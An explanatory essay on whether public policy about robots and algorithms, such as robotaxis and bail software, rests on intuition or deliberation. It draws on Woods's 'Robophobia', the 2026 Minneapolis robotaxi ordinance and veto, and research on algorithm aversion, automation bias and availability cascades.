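# Intuition and deliberation in public policy on robots and algorithms

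## What counts as a robot decider and as a deliberate policy

Public policy on robots and algorithms determines, among other things, which decisions a machine may make in place of a person. For example, a city council decides whether a taxi may run without a driver, a court system decides whether software may recommend bail, and a health regulator decides whether a program may renew a prescription. Officials rarely treat these questions as one subject.

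In the autumn of 2026, the Minneapolis city council considered requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would need a driver's license, and the company would have to pay them at least the minimum wage. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had been testing cars in the city since the previous winter, with people behind the wheel and no paying customers. Supporters of the ordinance feared that thousands of rideshare drivers would otherwise lose their work, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). They added that the rule would not take effect until October 2027, which left time to study the question. A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey said the mayor considered it "a back door ban". The council adopted the ordinance 7–6 on October 1 and Frey vetoed it the next day, according to the timeline on a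 local podcast's page, Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026). Two weeks later, supporters got seven votes to override the veto, two fewer than they needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

The council had held a public hearing in September, which MPR News described in *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told members that fares paid for the family's groceries, gas and rent. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said human drivers sometimes cancel without warning, and a driverless car might be better. Some speakers cited data on Waymo's lower crash rates. Phoenix Stremski, who lets a Tesla drive itself most of the time, said the car had tried to steer into a 15-foot-deep ditch during road construction. The speakers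 had plainly thought about the matter, but the council voted before it had city staff's full research report, and one member complained that the ordinance's authors had refused to wait for it.

### Woods's claim

In *Robophobia* (2022), the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that first reactions usually prevail over reasoned choice in policy on robots and algorithms. Most of the article catalogs robophobia, Woods's name for bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders. Part V makes the broader, central claim that we are "irrational in our embrace of technology", and that this embrace is "driven more by intuition than reasoned debate". Woods faults the policymaking process as much as the policies, and thinks governments go wrong most over "where to transfer control from a human decider to a robot decider". A transfer of control is any policy choice that lets a machine take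 over some or all of a decision from a person.

The claim is about how people embrace technology as well as how they reject it, so it includes rash enthusiasm.

Woods also advises governments to accept much more risk from algorithms than they do now. Woods thinks they should adopt a machine whenever it does better than the person it would replace, and sometimes when it does worse, if they are highly confident that it will soon do better. For some jobs, Woods would even make the machine the default, so that the burden fell on whoever wanted a person. A reader can reject all of this advice and still accept the diagnosis that councils and agencies decide these things badly. A council could also deliberate carefully and then refuse robotaxis.

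Much of the research that Woods collects as evidence for the diagnosis concerns individuals, such as patients who prefer a human diagnosis and clinicians and forecasters who prefer their own judgment to a model's. The passage on policymaking cites no study of how a legislature or an agency reached its decision. Woods's earlier, shorter essay, *Our Robophobia* (2020), does offer a suggestive case. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving test program after one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash, but changed no policy in response to the more than 1,000 people killed by human drivers on the state's roads that year. Still, findings about what individuals prefer do not show how governments decide, so for governments the diagnosis is better read as a hypothesis.

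The underlying dispute dates back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how a patient would behave. In clinical prediction, a practitioner weighs the case using training and intuition. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts. Woods recounts that studies repeatedly found advantages for the statistical method, and large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since supported Meehl across a range of fields. Practitioners mostly carried on as before, though Woods's evidence for this is uneven. Woods cites a study of patients to support the statement that doctors still favor their own intuitions, but another note cites a survey in which the overwhelming majority of clinical psychologists preferred their own judgment to mechanical models. Meehl's comparison was also simpler than the decisions a city council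 faces, because both sides agreed on what a good prediction was.

### Robot deciders and degrees of control

A robot decider is any machine, whether a physical robot or software, that makes a decision a person would otherwise make. The term covers both a driverless taxi and a spreadsheet. Woods grants that robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence differ in meaningful ways, but the term groups them because the policy choice is the same. For example, a machine replaces a human judge whether it is a robot in the courtroom or a program on a distant server that sends its rulings to the courthouse.

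Other legal scholars define robots differently. Woods notes that Ryan Calo, for example, kept the word "robot" for physical machines that sense, think and act, which excludes a laptop with a camera. The broad definition can include much older tools, since some psychologists count even actuarial tables and pocket calculators as algorithms. On that reading, Meehl's tables were robot deciders. But the broad definition excludes an airbag, which fires faster than anyone could choose to fire it and so takes no decision away from a person.

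Putting robotaxis and bail programs under one definition is useful for asking who should decide, but not for writing the safety rules that follow, because the two fail in different ways. A robotaxi can injure a bystander who never agreed to ride in it, and everyone on the street will know. A bail program's mistakes may show up only when somebody counts thousands of cases.

Control also comes in degrees, and many disputes are about the degree. At the low end, a machine advises, as when a program estimates how likely a defendant is to flee and a judge reads the estimate before ruling. It can also decide subject to approval, as when a program writes a prescription that no pharmacy will fill until a doctor signs it. A machine that decides subject to override acts at once while a person stands by to step in, which is the arrangement the Minneapolis ordinance would have imposed on robotaxis. Finally,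 a machine can decide alone. Waymo was running driverless cars in 15 cities by October 2026, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026).

Keeping a "human in the loop" usually means requiring that a person approve the machine's decisions or be able to override them. Approval and override differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An unsigned prescription isn't filled, but an automated car keeps driving when the person monitoring it dozes off. Practice can also differ from the official arrangement. A judge who always follows the program's estimate has handed over the decision, even if the statute leaves it with the judge. More human involvement doesn't always make a system safer. Woods suspects that partial automation may be more dangerous than either full automation or none, mostly because human attention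 lapses.

In these terms, the Minneapolis council was choosing between a car that a person could override and a car that would drive alone. Waymo would save little or nothing on drivers if it had to pay someone to sit in the driver's seat, which is presumably why the mayor saw that requirement as a ban.

### Intuition, deliberation and legislatures

Psychologists call a judgment intuitive when it comes quickly and with little effort, and the person cannot easily say what produced it. Deliberate thinking is slow, takes attention, and follows steps that the thinker could report and someone else could check. Daniel Kahneman popularized the pair as System 1 and System 2, though psychologists still argue over whether they are two separate kinds of process or two ends of one scale. A pedestrian who jumps back from a car with no driver at a crossing is relying on intuition. Comparing injuries per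 million miles for driverless cars and human drivers takes deliberation, and a pedestrian who has done so may still jump back.

Intuition tends to be reliable when people have had long practice and prompt feedback, as a taxi driver has with traffic. Council members voting on their first robotaxi rule have had neither, so their intuitions about robotaxis deserve less trust than the driver's intuitions about traffic.

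Hunches can also favor the machine. Woods reports experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, and cites research on automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output without enough checking. Woods concludes, "Pro-robot bias is no better than antirobot bias", and imagines lawmakers who eagerly adopt a "more efficient" criminal justice algorithm that turns out to amplify racial bias. Thousands of British students chanted "Fuck the algorithm" in 2020, and Woods takes the chant as a sign of how anxious people are about algorithms. But the students were protesting after a program that helped to sort them into universities had gone wrong. The example fits pro-robot bias better, because if anyone had been rash, it was the officials who put the program in charge.

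The psychologists' terms describe a person's thinking. A legislature has no System 1, because it is a group of people with a procedure for counting their votes, and they may back the same text for quite different reasons. No single train of thought, fast or slow, lies behind the Minneapolis ordinance. Some of the seven who backed it may have wanted mainly to protect drivers, and others to gain time until they knew more about safety.

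For the same reason, the length of a procedure is weak evidence of the quality of the thinking. In October 2025 Boston councilors proposed to keep robotaxis off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs. Even after the study, the cars would be allowed to run only with a human operator on board, Bloomberg Government reported in *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). As drafted, then, the proposal's main rule would stand whatever the study found. By contrast, the council in St. Paul, next door to Minneapolis, told its planning commission on October 14, 2026, to study autonomous vehicles, hear from disability advocates and rideshare drivers, and only then recommend rules. Council president Rebecca Noecker said that human monitors could be an answer but that it was too early to say, MPR News reported. She also admitted that St. Paul had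 more "breathing room" because no company was yet looking to come in.

A quick decision can be well grounded. A regulator who orders a fleet off the road within hours of engineers confirming a brake fault acts on good evidence, perhaps under a rule drafted calmly years before. Speed alone doesn't show that the Arizona governor's decision was poorly grounded either. Woods's complaint has force because the governor made no comparison with the deaths that human drivers cause.

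### Four checks of a deliberate policy

Nobody can observe policymakers' thinking directly, so a test of deliberate policy has to rely on what they put on the record. A policy counts as deliberate if policymakers state its goal, compare it with the alternative, use evidence that opponents can challenge, and give reasons to the people it affects. These criteria check the process, so a policy can meet all four and still turn out badly, or meet none and turn out well by luck.

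Stating the goal is harder than it sounds. Woods points out that a self-driving car that kept to five miles an hour would be safe, but nobody would use it. For bail programs, there are at least three reasonable definitions of a racially fair risk score, and no program can satisfy all of them at once, so officials have to choose. If they do not want to say what they are maximizing, Woods adds, "an algorithm is the wrong choice". Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance named two goals, jobs and safety, but a human monitor in a car that needs no monitoring would preserve a job without improving safety.

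Comparing a machine with the alternative means asking whether it does worse than whatever would otherwise do the task. In Woods's example, pilots correctly warned that computerized flight controls would bring new risks, but flying still became far safer. Some residents at the Minneapolis hearing made this comparison when they described Uber and Lyft drivers who broke the rules of the road.

Woods gives the best reason for demanding that evidence be open to challenge, though without stressing the demand. The makers and sellers of machines, Woods writes, have an "enormous economic incentive" to persuade people to adopt them. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers uses the company's own data from other cities. The figures may well be right, but a council still needs someone outside the company to test them, along with forecasts of how many drivers would lose their jobs. The staff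 report was the obvious place to start, but the Minneapolis council voted without it.

Accusations of thoughtlessness need the same scrutiny, because they are useful to the people who make them. In The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo*, the Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher said that Boston would be banning fully autonomous vehicles "based entirely on vibes". This is close to Woods's diagnosis, but Waymo has money at stake. The accusation has some basis, because the draft's study could not have changed its main rule, but concern for drivers' livelihoods does count as a reason.

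Giving reasons to those affected matters most to whoever loses. Mohammed stood to lose from driverless taxis and Salisbury from keeping them out, and each could fairly ask why. Knowing the reasons lets them look for mistakes and object. Minneapolis did rather well here, since council member Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, and Mayor Frey both argued their case in public. Frey wanted the state to take the lead, but a state bill had failed that spring and the existing law was unclear. Some council members thought the absence of rules allowed driverless cars, while Scott Dibble, a state senator drafting new legislation, thought it kept them off the road, as MPR News reported. The veto left that disagreement unresolved. Leaving a gap in the law is also a choice about control, so the mayor's choice has to pass the same four checks as the council's.

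## How people judge decisions made by machines

In the best-known studies of individuals behind Woods's diagnosis, people choose between a person's forecast and a formula's. Researchers use forecasts because they can eventually compare them with the outcome to see which was closer. In some experiments people showed algorithm aversion, a preference for a human decider over an algorithm. In the strict sense, the term means preferring the human even when they know that the algorithm does better. In other experiments people preferred the algorithm, which is called algorithm appreciation.

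### Abandoning a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class, from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

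The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's beside them, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast that fell within five percentiles of the true result.

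The model forecast better than the participants, though still poorly by most people's standards. In the practice rounds it missed by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants who competed with it. People who had watched it were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Three of the four further studies compared the same groups and found the same pattern. Two of them used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both forecasters in practice saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The result was weakest in the smaller airline study, where the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the people who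 had seen the model do better, but it held up in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by arguing that people forgive their own errors more readily than a model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it work and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors made no significant difference to people's confidence in themselves. Another measure, from the large airline study, complicates this account. People without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves, but the model got about six right and people got about two. Practice roughly halved both expectations, so people did learn something from their own mistakes, but they didn't act on it when they placed their bets.

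Woods overstates the effect in saying that these participants "immediately and almost completely lose faith" in an algorithm once it errs. Their confidence fell by half a point on a five-point scale, which is a moderate loss. In the large airline study, among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 percent of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

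### The opposite preference

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move toward a piece of advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers then calculated

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 percent, while ignoring the advice would give it a weight of zero.

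In one experiment, all participants received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the correct answer. The researchers told some participants that the figure was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and told the rest that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 45 percent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs (37 against 21 percent) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38 against 26 percent). The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and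 on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice described as coming from people.

People also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose between it and a human estimate. Using the airline task from the earlier studies, Logg and colleagues found that 88 percent of participants would rather have their pay depend on the algorithm than on another participant. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 percent still chose the algorithm. The exception was a group of 70 professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs, most of them in national security for the US government. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and those who received the algorithm's advice were less accurate than amateurs who also received it.

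The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The people in Logg's experiments had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had seen no record of performance either preferred the model or were indifferent. So people seem fairly willing to trust a formula at first, but less willing once they see it fail.

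If that is right, people should judge machines most harshly when they can see the machines' mistakes. Based on the experiments, we would expect more aversion to robotaxis, whose failures happen on public streets, than to bail programs, regardless of which does more harm.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight (34 percent, compared with 24 percent for the person's), but they should have adopted it almost entirely, because the average of 314 guesses is so much better than one guess.

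### What the pooled studies show

By 2025 there were enough experiments to pool in meta-analyses. Meta-analyses usually report a standardized difference called *d*. Here, *d* is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the person, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' responses vary. A negative *d* means that people favored the person.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average *d* of −0.21, a difference in favor of humans that psychologists conventionally call small. On a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, machines would score about a third of a point lower than people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated a human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person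 who rated a machine about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no preference.

The effects vary widely around the average. The researchers estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for people (−1.20) to a fairly strong one for machines (0.78). Reactions were worse in transportation and public safety than in business and management, and worse toward robots with bodies than toward plain algorithms. They have also become less negative over time, and the average is close to zero in the most recent years. The effects were smaller in more realistic experiments, which led Zehnle and colleagues to argue that some of the resistance is an artifact of how researchers study it. But only 21 of the 440 effects came from field settings, and only seven concerned transportation, so these data support few conclusions about robotaxis.

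In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the variation in 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether the machine is more capable than a person at the task, and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. People preferred the machine when they saw it as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and preferred the person in all other cases (*d* = −0.50). In the terms used above, the machine wins about 58 of 100 random pairings in the first case and loses about 64 in the second. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), gives the example of skin cancer. Patients often want a human doctor even when software identifies the disease more accurately, because they feel that a medical decision should consider their particular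 circumstances.

This rule matters in judging whether people who reject machines are irrational. Anyone who turns down a machine because they believe it is less capable is acting sensibly on that belief, and if the belief is false, they need better information. The figure of −0.50 combines these people with others who accept that the machine is more capable and still want a human, and only the second group is averse in the strict sense.

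The finer findings are less certain because the meta-analyses contradict one another. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least welcome, though based on only 13 effects. Qin and colleagues also found that people are more favorable to machines in their attitudes than in their behavior. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, found nearly the reverse among customers in 943 effects from 327 studies. Customers tended to be skeptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but chose them or bought from them about as readily as from human staff. The three teams categorized different studies in different ways, and comparing studies that differ in many respects gives only weak evidence about causes. But if Gelbrich and colleagues are right about customers, polls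 about a machine may poorly predict whether people will use it.

### Why people prefer a person

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the law student Jared Gaffe note that writers use the term "algorithm aversion" for three different situations: when the algorithm does better than people, when nobody knows which does better, and when people do better. Aversion looks like a mistake in the first situation and sensible in the last. Sunstein and Gaffe then describe several possible causes of aversion and emphasize five.

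One reason people resist algorithms is that they want to make their own choices. Some people like to plan their own vacations or pick their own stocks, and will accept a worse result to do so. Sunstein and Gaffe add that other people find choosing stressful and are glad to delegate it. The wish for agency explains less about public policy than about consumer choices, because it applies when the alternative to the algorithm is deciding for oneself. Defendants never set their own bail, for example, so the choice there is between a program and a judge.

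Moral qualms are more directly relevant. Many people feel that a human should decide who goes to jail or receives asylum, even if a program would predict better. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that this feeling is sometimes a quick emotional reaction that people haven't thought through. They also cite other researchers' worry that if aversion to algorithms is strongest in the gravest decisions, it does the most damage there. That follows only if accuracy matters most in those decisions, which people with moral qualms may well deny.

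People also believe in special human skill, especially their own. A cardiologist with twenty years' experience may doubt that a formula could do as well, and one unspoken reason may be that admitting it could would make that experience seem less valuable. But experience can also help people notice things an algorithm leaves out. In one study that Sunstein and Gaffe describe, corporate IT staff overruled an algorithm because they foresaw problems elsewhere in the company's systems that it did not account for.

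Ignorance of why algorithms work is the easiest cause of distrust to remedy. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a program that predicts which jokes a person will find funny better than the person's friends and family do. People reasonably distrust it because it has no sense of humor, but they become more willing to use it after learning that it matches their tastes with those of many others. Yet understanding an algorithm better can also make people more confident about overruling it, so an explanation may persuade them to use the algorithm without persuading them to follow its advice.

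The last of the five is the tendency to judge mach
 errors more harshly than human ones, which Dietvorst and colleagues found. Their participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may explain the harsher judgment, since a forecaster's mistakes are a better guide to its future performance if it cannot learn. The participants were right about a fixed formula, but they would be less right about a robotaxi fleet, where one software update can correct the same fault in every car.

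Even in a well-measured case, it can be hard to tell whether people are making an error. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss ride-hailing drivers who ignored an algorithm's advice about where to wait for passengers, especially when it contradicted their experience or sent them away from other drivers. The drivers seem to have acted from habit and conformity, but some may have earned more by ignoring the advice, because the company had designed the algorithm to make the best use of all its drivers together. Whether they were averse to a better decider depends on whether the algorithm is judged by the company's goal or by theirs.

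### Who gets the blame

Losing confidence in a machine is different from holding it responsible, and the evidence on blame is mixed. Woods cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to autonomous vehicles, and awarded their victims more money, than they did for human-operated cars that behaved the same way.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one had made a mistake, people put more blame on that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to defects in automated cars, and that relying on juries might be a poor way to set safety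 standards for them.

The judges compared a car that drove itself with a car that a person drove, while Awad's participants had a human and a machine in the same car. Perhaps people blame a machine much more heavily when there is no person to blame. If so, the human monitors that the Minneapolis ordinance would have put in robotaxis might have drawn blame away from faulty software.

### Bystanders, users and legislators

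Whether these findings apply to lawmakers depends partly on whether lawmakers judge as bystanders or as decision-makers. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that separates these roles. Bystanders, who rate advice they don't have to act on, showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. Decision-makers, who have to accept or reject a recommendation, generally preferred human advice, but their preference weakened when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little to do with them personally.

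A legislator fits neither role well. Voting on a bail program is a real decision, but most legislators will never stand before a judge who uses one, so they should feel less aversion to it than the people it will score. Robotaxis affect them more directly, since council members cross the same streets as everyone else. In both cases, legislators also run the risk that voters will blame them if the machine goes wrong, and these experiments include no comparable risk.

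Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a short commentary on the work of Logg and colleagues, relays the related idea that people may be more favorable to algorithms when deciding on behalf of others. This would make legislators more open to machines than consumers. But most of Logg's participants were guessing to win a bonus for themselves, so the idea doesn't explain their results well.

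The evidence is better for people whose own judgment the machine would replace. In both sets of experiments, participants were more willing to choose the algorithm over a stranger's judgment than over their own. A legislature that votes on bail software is comparing the machine with other people. Judges who write court rules for the same software are closer to comparing it with themselves, because they are among the people whose decisions it would take over. Judges might therefore be more reluctant than legislators to accept the software, regardless of how good it is.

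### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists distinguish two forms of the opposite failure, automation bias. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction despite having evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid did worse at monitoring the instruments than people without one.

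Algorithm appreciation is easy to confuse with automation bias, but it is a preference and can be well founded. Logg's participants improved their guesses about the photograph by relying on the advice, because it was nearly perfect. Relying on advice can also do harm. One question put to the security professionals and the amateurs asked whether a North American or European government, or the EU, would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12 percent, and it happened on December 29. Anyone who had started with a higher estimate and moved toward the advice became less accurate, and they could not tell from the word "algorithm" that they should resist the advice in this case.

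Woods notes that people sometimes come to rely too heavily on machines they distrusted at first, so early aversion does not protect against later automation bias. A hospital might resist a diagnostic program for years, adopt it, and within months have doctors who sign whatever it produces. Sunstein and Gaffe mention a motive that could hasten this change. An employee who follows an algorithm can point to it if the decision turns out badly, while one who departs from it is more exposed to blame. The same holds for an official who is given a risk score.

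### What makes people less averse

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. Across 89 effects, the average improvement was 0.23. This is about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues measured, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The most promising methods were telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

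Neither method shows whether the algorithm is good. A program that makes poor decisions can have many satisfied users, and a vendor can describe almost any task as objective. These methods may be harmless marketing for a company that has already tested its product. But a government that used them to win consent for a bail program would raise public trust without earning it, and would make automation bias more likely if the program were bad. Sunstein and Gaffe prefer to emphasize data on how much better the algorithm performs, which is more honest, provided the data exist and someone other than the seller has checked them.

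Giving people some control also makes them more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. People would use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, another experiment got a similar result by letting people choose how to train the algorithm, even though they couldn't change its answers afterward. So people may care more about having some control than about how much they have. A small right to adjust or appeal decisions might therefore greatly increase acceptance with little loss of accuracy, but a token amount of control could just as easily lead people to accept a bad system.

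### Is robophobia pervasive?

Woods writes that "Robophobia is pervasive", and sorts it into types. People expect machines to perform almost perfectly. They demand explanations from algorithms that they don't demand from human judges, who regularly issue orders without giving reasons. They judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. They also distrust machines from the start. For example, someone who would readily get into a stranger's car may hesitate to get into a driverless one. Finally, they insist on keeping a human in the loop, even when this makes the result somewhat worse.

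Of these types, the experiments best support harsher judgment of errors, at least where people have watched a forecaster at work. They give only modest support to distrust from the start, which is small on average and fading, and Logg and colleagues found the reverse. The demands for explanations and for human involvement are mostly rules and proposals, and an experiment on forecasting can't show whether a rule comes from bias. Woods grants that there may be good reasons to ask more of a machine's procedures, but puts off that question until after laying out the types. Because Woods has already defined robophobia as a bias, this means counting cases as bias before anyone has shown that they are.

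The strict test is whether people turn down a machine that does better. In the studies in Zehnle's data that presented the machine as the better performer, the average effect was −0.11, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. "Pervasive" is therefore too strong a word for people's attitudes to machines in general.

The claim holds up better for government decisions. The average in the same data was −0.45 for law and public safety, −0.40 for social welfare and −0.80 for transportation, compared with −0.12 for operations and management. Woods could fairly reply that these are the areas *Robophobia* is mainly about. But the three figures are based on only 50 effects in total, and in nine-tenths of the whole collection the participants had only read a description of the machine, so the figures are weak evidence about how people would vote on a robotaxi after a year of sharing the road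 with it.

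## How a first reaction becomes a law

Unease about a machine can become law only when many people express it, usually with a group organizing them, and officials expect acting on it to serve them better than doing nothing.

### From a vivid event to a public demand

The process often begins with a memorable event. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Many people can recall the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, after which California suspended the company. There were so many crashes that week involving only human drivers, and hardly any made the national news, that few people can recall a particular one. Anyone who relies on memory alone will probably overrate the danger of robotaxis compared with ordinary cars.

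The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), explained how this habit can grow into a public demand for regulation. They define an availability cascade as a "self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation". The more people talk about a danger, the more easily others think of examples and the more plausible they find it, so they talk about it too.

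Kuran and Sunstein identify two motives that keep a cascade going. The first is informational: people who know little about a risk reasonably treat other people's concern as evidence. If nine neighbors say that robotaxis are dangerous, the tenth may believe them without realizing that eight were repeating the first. The second is reputational: people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet, or join in, because they don't want to seem callous. People can then appear to agree much more strongly than anyone's evidence supports. Elected officials feel the same pressure and can give way to it quickly. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police robots use deadly force, but reversed themselves a week later amid protests.

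Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs." One of their main examples comes from Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents organized after reports that the chemicals were leaking. The story became national news, the government moved hundreds of families out, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to residents' health was much weaker than the alarm suggested. The residents could fairly reply that they shouldn't have had to stay there until the science was settled.

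Companies can also be availability entrepreneurs. Waymo promotes its cars on the grounds that the software "does not get drunk, tired or distracted", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars* (2025). The claim is true, and it persuades by reminding people of drunk drivers.

Officials also have a reason to favor caution about machines. Suppose human drivers would kill ten people in a city next year, and robotaxis doing the same driving would kill four. An official who allows the robotaxis will face four grieving families and reporters asking who approved the cars, and nobody will be able to identify the people that decision saved. If the official keeps the robotaxis out, he or she will rarely have to answer for the ten deaths, because voters blame the drivers. The official may understand the figures and still refuse,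 so a careful calculation about blame can produce the same rule as a gut reaction.

The theory is easy to misuse, because anyone can call a concern they don't share a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good by drawing attention to dangers officials have neglected. To show that a cascade led to a bad rule, a critic needs an independent measure of the risk and evidence that officials were responding to the alarm.

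### What Americans think of driverless cars

Most Americans are uneasy about driverless cars, and very few have been in one. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how they would feel about riding in one. Seventy-one percent expected to be uncomfortable, including 43 percent who chose the strongest answer. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40 percent of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't. Riding may reassure people, but people who are already at ease are also more likely to take a ride, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

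YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) measured beliefs about safety more directly than questions about comfort do. In early May the pollster asked 1,112 adult citizens, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" Sixty-five percent chose a car driven by an average person and 7 percent chose a driverless car, while the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. When the human-driven option was "a car driven by you", 72 percent chose it and 8 percent chose the driverless car. Waymo's cars, however, have a lower crash rate than human-driven ones, according to an insurance industry study cited in Rogelberg's *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026). YouGov's question named no company, so some respondents may have had other cars in mind.

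People who turn down a robotaxi for this reason are probably wrong about which car is safer, but they aren't averse to machines in the strict sense. Their belief may not be firm. Only 34 percent of the same respondents thought that widespread use of driverless cars would increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic. So at least 31 percent must have considered the human-driven car safer today without expecting more deaths or injuries if driverless cars became widespread.

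The public also has objections besides safety. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 percent picked job losses for human drivers, the same share that picked technical malfunctions. Fifty-one percent opposed allowing the taxis in their city or town, and 31 percent supported it. A city council that kept them out would have public opinion on its side. Better crash statistics would address only some of the opposition.

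### The Minneapolis ordinance

The headline on Rogelberg's article attributes the Minneapolis proposal to Americans' worries about driverless cars. Local history suggests other causes. Waymo began testing in the city in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, and the council learned of the tests from the press. Council member Robin Wonsley complained in *Ward 2 Updates*, a newsletter to constituents, that Waymo had told Mayor Jacob Frey's administration a week earlier and that nobody had passed this on to the council or the public (Wonsley, 2025).

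Several members had taken positions by early December. Jamal Osman, whose ward has a large East African community with many rideshare drivers, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that Waymo would "put thousands of people out of work". Aisha Chughtai, the council's vice president, said she would support a ban because the city shouldn't allow companies to experiment on its residents. Wonsley compared Waymo's arrival to that of Uber and Lyft a decade earlier, when city leaders failed to act and then spent years catching up. A spokesperson for Frey said the technology was clearly coming but that companies had to work with local governments to introduce it responsibly.

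The state had been working on the question for much longer. Governor Tim Walz convened a task force in 2019, and in 2025 it recommended allowing driverless cars under new regulations, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). In March 2026 a House committee heard a bill from Jon Koznick, a Republican, for a statewide framework. Legislators of both parties agreed that the state needed rules but disagreed about the cars' safety and effect on the local economy, and no bill passed.

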